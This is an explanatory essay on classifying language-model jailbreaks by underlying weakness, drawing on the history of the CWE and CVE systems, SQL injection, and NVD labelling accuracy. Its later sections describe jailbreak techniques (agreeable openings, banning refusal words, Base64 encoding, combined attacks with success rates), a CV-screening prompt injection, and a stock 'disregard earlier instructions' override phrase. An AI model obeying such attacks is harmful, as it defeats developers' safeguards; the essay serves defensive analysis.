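# Classifying Jailbreaks by Underlying Weakness

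## What a jailbreak, a weakness and a vulnerability are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Companies that offer such models to the public add safeguards intended to stop people from using them for harm. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers mostly record jailbreaks one at a time, as a set of prompts and the model versions on which they worked. People in software security also record flaws one at a time, but they keep a second list that sorts flaws by the kind of mistake that caused them.

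### The safeguards around a deployed model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The next layer is safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they rate as dangerous. Access limits restrict who may use which model, and monitoring means reviewing past usage for signs of misuse.

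Anthropic uses all four for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories. Anthropic means to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits. It means to allow ordinary defensive work, such as debugging or installing patches. Low-risk dual use falls between these and includes looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic is not very worried about this category, but still blocks a large fraction of it as a "safety margin", accepting that it will block some harmless requests in order to stop more dangerous ones.

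A user who rewords a harmless request until the classifier lets it through has bypassed a safeguard but has not obtained anything the safeguard exists to prevent, so this is not a jailbreak in the strict sense. Anthropic also treats techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as out of scope, because the company publishes those prompts itself. What counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on the developer's policy as well as the model's behaviour.

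A model can also run with some of these layers but not others. When Anthropic investigated incidents in its cybersecurity tests, it found that the three models involved had run without classifiers or monitoring but with their safety training. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described exempting some users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand. The same prompt can succeed in one setting and fail in another on an identical model, so knowing that someone jailbroke a model isn't enough to tell which layer failed.

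### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different attack, though the programmer Willison (2024) complained that people often use its name for jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model follows that text instead of only scoring it. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else.

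Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different victims. The person who types a jailbreak is the attacker, and the developer's policy is the target. In prompt injection, the user is often the victim, and the output may be harmless text that a safety classifier would not flag, such as the approval of a CV. An attacker can also combine the two by hiding a jailbreak in a web page. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak prompt more broadly, as one that attempts to violate either a model's guardrails or its "instruction hierarchy", the order of precedence among the developer's text, the user's and everything else. This definition also covers much of prompt injection.

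### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, attack pattern

The *CAPEC Glossary* from MITRE, a non-profit that maintains several of software security's reference lists, defines the field's basic terms. A weakness is a condition in a component that could, under some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. An exploit is an input or action that takes advantage of a weakness to cause a harmful technical effect, such as running unauthorised code. A vulnerability is a flaw in a component that results from a weakness and that an attacker can exploit. A weakness can become a vulnerability even if the exploit exists only in theory. An attack pattern is the common approach behind many exploits of the same weakness.

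Four public systems record these things:

- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each known vulnerability in a particular product.
- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of weakness, apart from any one product.
- The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists attack patterns.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) expresses the severity of a vulnerability as a number up to 10.

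MITRE links CWE entries to CAPEC patterns so that people who test software can see how attackers find and use each weakness.

### One web form, from flaw to repair

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose that a login form takes a username and the program behind it pastes the name into a command:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...'`

When a visitor types `ana`, the database returns the row for Ana. But if they type `ana' OR 'a'='a`, the database runs part of their data as code. The first quotation mark they typed closes the quotation early, and the text after it adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user.

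MITRE's *CWE-89* describes this mistake without referring to any product. A program builds an SQL command from outside input and fails to neutralise characters that could change what the command does. The entry's title now names the mistake, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". MITRE keeps "SQL injection" as an alternate term and calls it an "attack-oriented phrase". The entry was named after the attack, "SQL Injection", until April 2008, and MITRE renamed it six times between then and June 2010.

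One product with this weakness was BillQuick Web Suite, a billing program. According to NIST's *CVE-2021-42258*, a record in the US standards agency's vulnerability database, an attacker with no account could inject SQL through the username field and then run commands on the server. Criminals did this in October 2021 to install ransomware. The record lists the affected versions, 2018 through 2021 before 22.0.9.1, and the label CWE-89. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-42258* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a CVSS score of 9.8 ("critical") under version 3 of the scale and 6.8 ("medium") under version 2, so people can disagree about how severe a flaw is even when they use an established scoring system.

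Version 22.0.9.1 fixed this one vulnerability, but parameterised queries prevent every vulnerability of this kind. The program first sends the database a command with a blank where the username belongs, and the database sets the command's structure. The program then sends the username separately, as a value that the database can compare with stored names but cannot execute, so nothing a visitor types can alter the command.

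CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends this repair over filtering out suspicious characters, which the two US agencies call brittle. It also notes that the MySQL database has offered the repair since 2004. MITRE's example of the problem with filters is the surname O'Reilly, which contains the apostrophe that an attacker needs.

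Fixing one instance of a weakness can leave others of the same kind open, which is why it helps to think in classes. MITRE recounts that in 2008 attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string, which worked against many different programs because they shared a mistake. The same kind of mistake can also recur within one product. NIST's *CVE-2023-34362* describes an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit Transfer, which attackers exploited in May and June 2023 and which the vendor fixed, on one branch of the software, in version 2021.0.6. NIST's *CVE-2023-36934* describes another SQL injection flaw in the same web application, fixed on the same branch in version 2021.0.9. The identifiers alone don't show that the two flaws are related. CISA and the FBI therefore ask manufacturers to supply accurate CWE labels, which let the industry track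 classes of defect and let customers see where a vendor's practices need work.

The repair removes the class only if developers use it everywhere and the repair itself is correct. OSV's *DRUPAL-CORE-2026-004* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw in the part of Drupal, a system for building websites, that is meant to make database queries safe. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Drupal Core* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. SQL injection did not disappear in twenty years, even though the repair was known. David C writes that it is now rare in websites, while CISA and the FBI described it in 2024 as a persistent defect in commercial software products. Both statements may well be true, since they describe different populations.

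### A jailbreak in the same boxes

In June 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described how US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access, which it later restored. Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The seriousness of the finding remained in dispute. In software, a case with consequences on that scale would have had an entry in each of the field's lists.

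| What the field records | The BillQuick flaw | A jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The text typed into the username field | The prompts or conversation |
| Attack pattern | SQL injection as a method | Technique labels from research |
| Vulnerability | CVE-2021-42258, with affected versions | A report to the vendor; affected versions hard to state |
| Severity | CVSS 9.8 | A draft scale from one developer |
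| Weakness | CWE-89 | Empty |
| Repair for the class | Parameterised queries | Empty |

The top two rows are easy to fill. Hong and colleagues gathered 445,752 jailbreak prompt pairs from 48 sources, and their attack taxonomy labels techniques such as encoding a request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, or escalating over several turns. These labels describe what the attacker does but don't explain why it works.

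The vulnerability row is only partly filled. For BillQuick, a version number shows whether a given copy has the flaw. For a jailbreak, Hong and colleagues show that measured success depends on the target model, the attacker's access, the attack and defence settings, the sample of prompts and the program that rates whether an output is harmful (the "judger"). The same output can count as a success or a failure depending on the description of harmful behaviour given to the judger. A developer can also change its classifiers without renaming the model, and Anthropic expects to adjust its own over time. Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, but these reports go to one company for review, whereas CVE records are public.

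Anthropic has drafted a five-band scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It combines scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The draft covers only cybersecurity.

The weakness row has no shared entry that people can cite when tracking jailbreaks. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, includes prompt injection and unchecked model output but has no entry for jailbreaks as such, and it says that AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. Hong and colleagues propose a taxonomy of model-side failure conditions, separate from their taxonomy of techniques, though one attack can have several labels.

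Jailbreaks also have no fix comparable to the parameterised query for SQL injection. David C argues that even prompt injection may never have one, because a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions for a fix to enforce. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, also called prompt injection an unsolved problem (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). Jailbreaks seem even less like SQL injection. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be open to them, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the problem is what those instructions ask for.

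Without such a repair, developers have only defences that tend not to carry over from one attack to the next. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports that one stock phrase, telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. The paper compares this with memory errors in the programming languages C and C++, where decades of defensive research had little success and the best solution was to move to languages that rule the errors out. A repair for a class of jailbreaks would work like those safer languages, but nobody has yet found one.

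### The question and four answers

Filling the weakness row requires kinds of jailbreak distinct enough that people can track them across models and test a fix against a whole kind rather than against the prompts in one report. One approach is to sort jailbreaks by cause, meaning the properties a model acquires in training that leave it open to attack. Another is to sort them by technique, because anyone can observe what an attacker did, while the cause is often conjecture. A third is to rate severity first, on the grounds that vendors and governments need to know how dangerous a jailbreak is before they need to know what kind it is. A fourth view is that no division into weaknesses is possible, because all jailbreaks exploit the same general property of language models and any list would divide that property arbitrarily.

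## How the Common Weakness Enumeration was built and where it failed

People had been sorting software flaws into kinds for about thirty years before MITRE launched CWE in 2006. Under the early schemes, two competent people could put the same flaw in different classes without either being wrong, and anyone sorting jailbreaks will also meet this problem. CWE has the same problem, and MITRE has changed the list several times to limit it. Researchers have measured how well people apply the list.

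### Flaw taxonomies before CWE

In the 1970s, two American projects collected and classified flaws in operating systems. RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, published seven classes in 1976. Some were fairly specific, such as incomplete checking of parameters, but one, "exploitable logic error", could include almost any flaw. The more ambitious Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, aimed to turn each class into a pattern that people could search for in unexamined systems. Its final report, in 1978, listed four broad classes: improper protection (code running with the wrong rights or poorly isolated), improper validation, improper synchronisation, and the wrong choice of operation or operand.

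In 1994, Carl Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory sorted the same 50 flaws in three ways: by how each flaw got in (on purpose or by accident), when in the system's life it got in, and where in the system it was.

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) started from the premise that a taxonomy should classify each thing uniquely, as biologists always place two animals of one species in the same groups. They objected that the flaw taxonomies didn't do this, because a flaw's class depended on the classifier's viewpoint and the level of abstraction used to describe the flaw.

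One standard kind of flaw fits three of the four Protection Analysis classes. A program that runs with administrator's rights has to write a log to a file that the user names. It checks that the user may write to the file, then opens it. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the program overwrites the password file. From inside the program, this looks like a validation mistake, because the program relied on a check that no longer held. From the operating system's side, it looks like a synchronisation mistake, because checking and opening should have been one indivisible step. Someone thinking about the design might call it a protection mistake, because the program should never have held administrator's rights while handling a user's file. Learning more about the flaw wouldn't settle which class is right.

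Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed a way round this. He broke each vulnerability into small parts called "primitive conditions" instead of assigning the whole vulnerability to a class. In the log example, these might be that the program has rights the user lacks, that the user controls what the file name refers to, and that time passes between the check and the opening. People who disagree about the class can still agree on these conditions, and removing any one of them stops the attack. Bishop hypothesized that preventing such conditions would also prevent vulnerabilities nobody had found yet. A developer would likewise want addressing a class of jailbreaks to prevent jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

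### From CVE records to a list of weaknesses

MITRE had been sorting CVE records into rough categories for its own use, but makers of code-scanning tools needed finer ones. "Buffer overflow", for example, covered ten code constructs that a tool had to look for. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to serve their script to other visitors, covered eight kinds of problem. In 2005 MITRE revised its categories for these companies as part of a NIST project, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, on testing their tools.

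The result was PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers. Christey (2006) presented it as a draft intended "to spur progress in vulnerability classification". According to MITRE (2007), it contained 1,500 real examples from CVE and 300 types of weakness, including 10 types of buffer error and 19 types of mistake with special characters or reserved words. Christey collected examples first, mostly from 2005 and 2006, and reviewed every issue flagged "other". This last step is probably the one most worth copying, because cases that fit nowhere show which classes are missing. A scheme designed from theory has no such cases to check.

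MITRE also recorded several difficulties, all of which CWE still has. Some vulnerabilities resulted from others, some had several contributing factors, and some examples fit no category. Christey also had difficulty separating attacks from vulnerabilities.

MITRE then combined PLOVER with two other efforts from 2005. One was Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a short classification scheme for developers by Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw. The other was CLASP, John Viega's process for bringing security into the early stages of development, and it included its own error categories. MITRE also borrowed from Landwehr's classes when it arranged the entries for developers, so part of what Bishop and Bailey criticised survives in CWE.

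The list has roughly tripled since PLOVER. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it had 944 weaknesses in version 4.20 (April 2026) and has 956 in version 5.0 (28 October 2026). Version 5.0 has 1,477 entries in total because CWE also gives numbers to groups and selections of weaknesses.

### Levels, views and categories

Since people describe flaws at different levels of abstraction, MITRE built the levels into the list. Each specific weakness has a more abstract parent, which may have a parent of its own. MITRE defines the levels partly by how many aspects of a mistake an entry specifies, such as the program's behaviour, the resource involved or the programming language.

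| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract description of a mistake | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | Usually one or two aspects, independent of any language or technology | CWE-119, improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer |
| Base | Usually two or three aspects, with enough detail for specific methods of detection and prevention | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write |
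| Variant | Usually three to five aspects, often for one language or technology | CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow |

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) advises labellers to use a base or variant entry whenever possible, a class only if nothing more specific is accurate, and a pillar almost never. This is because a developer can tell what to change from "out-of-bounds write" but not from "improper control of a resource".

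A category is an informal group of entries that share a characteristic, not a weakness itself. People confused categories with classes for years, so MITRE renamed categories "groupings" in version 5.0. A view is a selection of entries for a particular purpose, arranged as a flat list or a tree. MITRE counted 387 categories and 55 views in version 4.20. The most influential view is a simplified set of 130 weaknesses that NIST's analysts use to label CVE records.

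The choice of view can change statistics a great deal. MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses every year, and until 2025 it first converted all labels to the 130-entry view, which replaced specific labels with their parents. MITRE reports that after it stopped doing this in 2025, CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records, but would have had 633 if MITRE had still counted its children's records. The entry dropped out of the top 25, though the software hadn't necessarily improved. Anyone who publishes trends in jailbreak classes will have to keep counting at the same level, or they will report changes of this kind as progress.

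### Chains and composites

In a chain, one weakness leads to another. Suppose a program reads a record count from a file and multiplies it by 16, the size of each record in bytes, to work out how much memory to reserve. It stores the product in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. An attacker sets the count to 268,435,457. The true product is 4,294,967,312, which doesn't fit, so the stored number wraps past zero to 16. The program reserves 16 bytes, enough for one record. It then starts copying the records, and the second one overwrites memory that belongs to something else.

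First the program didn't check the count (CWE-20, improper input validation), then the multiplication overflowed (CWE-190, integer overflow), and finally the program wrote outside its buffer (CWE-119). Bojanova's *BF Expressive Power* gives this same chain of mistakes for a real vulnerability, CVE-2018-5907. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which NIST adds details to CVE records, labels that vulnerability as an integer overflow. Bojanova, who leads an alternative classification project at NIST, thinks the missing check is the root cause.

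But CWE-20 is so broad that MITRE discourages people from using it as a label, so a labeller who follows MITRE's advice about levels will avoid the answer Bojanova considers correct. The repair doesn't identify the root cause either, because a limit on the count, a multiplication that reports overflow, or a bounds check before each write would all stop this attack. They differ in which other attacks they would stop, and that depends on the rest of the program. Naming the root cause in a chain of weaknesses is therefore partly a choice about where to intervene.

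A composite is a set of weaknesses that must all be present at once. MITRE treats cross-site request forgery as a composite. In this attack, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site acts on it. The attack needs, among other things, a login that is still active and a site that doesn't check where requests come from. Fixing either one stops the attack.

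CWE can express chains, but the records people search often omit them. *Automated Mapping of CVE Vulnerability Records to MITRE CWE Weaknesses* (2023) gives the example of CVE-2022-36796, a WordPress plugin flaw in which request forgery leads to cross-site scripting. NVD lists both labels but doesn't show which weakness led to the other.

### How often the labels are right

Many records have no useful label. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) reports that 25.39% of records in NVD and 42.33% in the database of Red Hat, a software company, had no CWE. NVD also has two placeholders, "Other" and "insufficient information", for when an analyst can't choose an entry.

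When both databases labelled the same vulnerability, the labels differed in 44.3% of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement, because two labels can describe the same mistake at different levels of detail. For CVE-2023-38545, NVD has CWE-787 and Red Hat has CWE-119, a more abstract entry for the same mistake. Still, someone who searches for only one of these numbers will miss the record in one of the databases.

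*Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) gives three reasons why people assign abstract labels such as CWE-119. For CVE-2019-7098, the public record had no code or details, so nobody outside the vendor could have been more specific. For CVE-2019-15554, the details were public, but the closest specific entry didn't suit memory-safe languages such as Rust. For CVE-2019-14363, the details were public and suitable entries existed, but the labeller still used the abstract one. The remedies are fuller disclosure, a new entry and better labelling, respectively, and a count of abstract labels can't show which is needed.

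*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of accuracy. It checked NVD's labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software against the code that fixed them. The researchers built a tool from several language models that describes each vulnerability and each CWE entry under the same headings, such as root cause, trigger and consequence, and then looks for the closest match. They did not train it on NVD's labels because they were testing those labels. When the tool and NVD disagreed, another model judged whether NVD's label was still defensible.

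The tool and NVD assigned the same entry in 49.70% of cases. In another 25.01%, the two entries overlapped, usually because one was broader than the other or next to it in the tree. NVD's label was defensible on a different reading in 6.36% of cases, and the evidence contradicted it in 3.63%. In the remaining 15.30%, only NVD's label was correct.

The first of these figures makes NVD look worse than it should. The tool could choose only from the 842 entries that MITRE allows for labelling, so it could never match the more than 16% of records whose NVD label was outside that set. Without those records, the exact matches come to roughly 59%. The tool also seems to have been less reliable on the full sample than in testing. The researchers tested it on 100 cases where two of them agreed that NVD's label was clearly right. It made a real error in 8% of those cases, about half its rate on the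 full sample. The figure for contradicted labels is more reliable, because two people reviewed all 564 of them by hand. They confirmed 434, or 2.8% of the sample, which suggests that outright errors in NVD's labels are fairly rare, though imprecise labels are common.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of weakness:

| NVD's label | Same entry as the tool | Contradicted by the evidence | NVD right, tool wrong |
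|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 89.07% | 1.52% | 5.07% |
| SQL injection | 83.90% | 2.95% | 7.03% |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 44.28% | 11.94% | 7.96% |
| Incorrect authorisation | 26.40% | 1.20% | 39.60% |
| Use after free | 21.81% | 3.36% | 3.36% |
| Improper input validation | 0.00% | 2.60% | 30.80% |

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection have the best results. People have known about both for decades, advisories describe them in standard words, and each has a standard repair that is easy to recognise in a patch. Authorisation flaws are harder because whether someone should have had access depends on the developer's intent, which the code may not show. The high error rate of the tool in that row suggests that it had this problem too. Jailbreaks are similar, since what counts as one also depends on the developer's policy.

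Nong and colleagues found that severe vulnerabilities were labeled no better than mild ones, with exact matches for 49.09% of critical flaws and 50.30% of medium ones. They also argue that contradicted labels have become more common, rising from 1–3% in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% since 2021. But the yearly figures are noisy, and the highest was 6.06% in 2019, so this is weak evidence that labeling has gotten worse.

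### What the wrong labels have in common

The most common mistake, accounting for 23.1% of the 434 confirmed errors, was to label the consequence instead of the cause. CVE-2026-26014, for example, is a flaw in a program that uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that needs a new number (a nonce) for every message under the same key. The program picked its nonces at random, so it could use one twice, which would let an attacker recover an authentication key and forge messages. NVD labeled the flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which describes what happened to the key. The label for the mistake itself is CWE-323, reusing a nonce. A developer who searched for similar flaws under CWE-200 would find all sorts of leaks, few of which needed the same repair.

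This error is easy to make because some CWE entries describe outcomes. CVE descriptions tend to focus on what an attacker can do, and "exposure of sensitive information" applies to almost any vulnerability that lets an attacker steal data. Jailbreak reports have the same bias because they usually lead with the harmful output someone obtained.

In another 21.3% of the errors, the label named the right family of weakness but the wrong member. The description of CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, mentions only a "heap buffer overflow", and NVD labelled it an out-of-bounds write. The crash report and the patch show that the program was reading past the buffer. Nong and colleagues attribute the error to the description, which doesn't say whether the program was reading or writing. The 130-entry view makes such errors more likely because it has no entry for heap-based overflows. They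 go under the parent entry, out-of-bounds write, even when the program was reading.

In 19.5% of the errors, the labeller recognised an injection flaw but named the wrong interpreter, such as a database when the program was executing Python. A further 15.3% confused kinds of access control, most often authentication (who someone is) with authorisation (what they may do). Some records had also accumulated labels that nobody removed. In CVE-2024-25639, an application displayed an AI model's answers without cleaning them, so prompt injection could lead to cross-site scripting. The original labels were correct, but NVD added one for command injection when no command was involved.

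The 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and 94.8% of these pairs occurred only once. In 80.5% of the errors, the right label belonged to a different family. MITRE will therefore not reduce errors much by fixing individual entries, for example by adding warnings about mix-ups. Labellers need better evidence, and often that means the patch.

### The backlog

NIST used to try to analyse every CVE record. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST statement in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse them all and began to focus on the highest-risk vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and that users can ask for a record from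 this category by email. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

The Commerce Department's inspector general was less inclined to blame the volume alone, and concluded in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) that NIST had not managed the database well enough to clear the backlog or keep up with new submissions.

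Choosing CWE labels was probably a small part of the work. Nong and colleagues timed three people who knew security as they labelled vulnerabilities, and the median time was 4.2 minutes per vulnerability. At 3,500 new records a month, the rate the researchers assume, labelling would take about 245 hours a month, less than two people's full-time work. The study was small, and the labellers had the advisory, patch and code in front of them, which must have saved time. But NIST's analysts also added severity scores and lists of affected products, and the labels waited in the same queue.

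The delay also leaves mistakes uncorrected. NIST has not scheduled an analysis of CVE-2026-28211, the Python flaw with a database-query label, so the wrong label may well be permanent.

### The Bugs Framework

NIST has developed an alternative, the Bugs Framework, which Bojanova has led since 2014. She argues that CWE's descriptions are imprecise, that its entries overlap and leave gaps, and that they don't make clear what causes what. A new entry added to fill a gap may also overlap with old ones. NIST (2024) adds that the existing lists have no systematic method for tracing a failure to its root cause.

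One result is that people can't always tell when two vulnerabilities come from the same mistake. Bojanova names three pairs of CVE records in which both records describe the same bug. In one pair, the developers patched the bug twice, with separate changes to two versions of the product. If the records had described the whole chain from the start, the match would have been easy to see.

NIST's Bugs Framework defines a weakness by one cause, one operation and one consequence, each from a fixed list, instead of by a prose description. The cause is either a bug, meaning a mistake in the code, or a fault, meaning a bad state that an earlier weakness produced. The consequence of each weakness is the cause of the next, so a vulnerability is a chain of weaknesses from the first bug to the final failure. The designers prevent overlap by assigning each operation to only one class.

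Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, shows the difference. In Bojanova's account, the program fails to verify an input, then moves a pointer past the end of a buffer, then reads from there. NVD labels the flaw CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, which describes only the last step. The programmer's mistake was in the first step, but a general defence against bad reads would have to catch the last.

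This improves how people can describe a flaw, but two people describing the same flaw may still produce different chains. Even when the classes are defined so that they don't overlap, the labeller has to decide which operation failed first, and needs the code to do that. Bojanova also writes that the framework will have its full power "once fully developed". And it relies on being able to list the operations that a program performs, such as checking an input or moving a pointer. Nobody has a comparable list of the operations inside a language model that determine whether it refuses.

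### Repairs to CWE

MITRE kept its list and tried to change how people use it. Every entry now has a usage note that marks it as allowed for labelling, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited. For example, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* is marked as prohibited because it is a category, and people frequently misuse categories. The note also includes suggestions for what to consider instead. MITRE has discouraged labelling with categories since 2019.

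The notes may be working, because the share of discouraged labels among those assigned to top-25 weaknesses fell from 10.19% in the 2024 list to 5.42% in the 2025 list, after years at around 10% or 11%. Some of the fall comes from a change MITRE made to its counting method that year, but MITRE says the share also fell under the old method. Nong and colleagues' figure of more than 16% is compatible with these shares because it covers records since 2017 and every CWE entry, not only the top 25.

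MITRE has also pushed the organisations that publish CVE records, known as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to supply the labels themselves. Many CNAs are vendors, who can see the code and the patch. The share of records with a label from the publishing CNA rose from 53% to 67% between the 2024 and 2025 datasets. These labels can be more accurate than an analyst's. For CVE-2024-25618, the CNA correctly chose improper authentication, while NIST's analysts chose missing authentication. CVE-2024-42477 was published with the correct label, and an analyst added an incorrect one three days later.

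Vendors vary in how accurately they label, however. Nong and colleagues found exact matches in 83.54% of records from Wordfence, a company that secures WordPress sites, and in 39.20% of those from Red Hat. They recommend treating the source of a label as a guide to its reliability. That is sensible, but part of the gap may come from the kinds of flaw each organisation handles, since cross-site scripting is common in WordPress plugins and is the easiest weakness in the table above to label. For its 2025 ranking, MITRE (2025) set aside 9,468 records from 281 CNAs, or 24% of the dataset, because their labels might need changing, and used a language model to suggest alternatives.

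Version 5.0 lets an entry specify which aspects of a mistake it covers, such as the behaviour or the resource, and lets a link between two entries specify which aspect separates them. MITRE also added an "Overlaps" relation for entries that partly cover the same mistakes, a situation it describes as uncommon. Nong and colleagues classify a quarter of all labels as overlapping, but they include cases in which one entry is a broader version of the other, so the two claims are compatible. It is too early to know whether labellers will use the new information.

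### Requirements for any list of weaknesses

CWE's history suggests seven requirements, and each one can be tested on a proposed list before anyone adopts it.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| People choose the same entry | Two people label new cases separately, from the same evidence. Report how often they agree, for each entry and each level. |
| Entries describe causes | Remove the property that an entry names. The attacks under that entry should stop, including ones that nobody used in designing the fix. |
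| Entries are specific enough to act on | Count the labels that are missing, "other", or too broad to suggest a repair. Review these cases for missing entries. |
| Records keep the order of causes | Someone who reads only the record can say which weakness led to which. |
| Overlaps are explicit | For every two entries that labellers confuse, the list explains how to choose between them. |
| Records contain enough evidence | A second labeller can reach the same label from the record alone. |
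| Labelling keeps up with reports | Multiply the time per label by the number of new reports, and compare the result with the staff time available. |

The agreement test takes the least work, because it needs only some cases and a few people, who don't have to know why an attack works. The test for causes takes the most, and for jailbreaks it may require retraining a model. The two tests can also favour different lists, since labels for techniques should do better on agreement, while labels for causes should do better on repair, but only if people can establish the cause.

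## The case for classes based on causes in training

Some researchers argue that jailbreaks which look unrelated often depend on the same gap in a model's training. If they are right, closing that gap would stop all of those jailbreaks, including ones nobody has tried yet, much as parameterised queries block SQL injection. They have proposed only a handful of causes so far. They have tested one of these, safety training that reaches only the start of an answer, by changing the training and repeating the attacks.

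### Two ways for safety training to fail

This line of work began with *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and narrower set of examples. Wei and colleagues thought this training process leaves the model with two weaknesses.

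One cause is called competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. For example, the attacker may ask the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes, so the model tends to go on to answer.

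The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. A large model can read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, because it saw Base64 in pretraining. The examples of refusal in its safety training probably contain no Base64. The model may therefore answer an encoded request that it would have refused in plain English.

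Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks. They tried 30 methods, including a control that simply made the request, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' safety testing. They labelled every answer by hand and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

| Attack | Proposed cause | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
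|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request | None (control) | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for an agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Asking for a neutral greeting instead | None (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Forbidding the usual words of refusal | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | None (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
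| Agreeable opening, forbidden words and Base64 together | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with limits on style, content and format | Both | 94% | 81% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are the most informative rows because they keep the form of the attack but remove the conflict between goals. On GPT-4, successes fell from 7 requests to 2 with the neutral greeting and from 8 to none with the reversed rules. The strongest combination also worked on 93% of 317 further requests on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude, and the researchers had not seen these requests when they designed the attacks.

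Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo provide some evidence for mismatched generalisation. An attack that relies on an ability that safety training did not cover should fail on a model that lacks the ability. The Base64 attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than GPT-4, and 91% of the model's answers were off topic or confused because it could not read the encoding well enough. But the two models differ in many other ways too.

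Results for Claude v1.3 show why it might help to track causes as well as techniques. Three of the four popular role-play prompts in the test worked on at least half of the requests to GPT-4, but almost none worked on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request inside one of these role-plays, so Anthropic had probably trained it to reject the format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded on Claude. Role-play would therefore look fixed for this model in a list of techniques, but a list of causes would still include competing objectives as an unsolved weakness.

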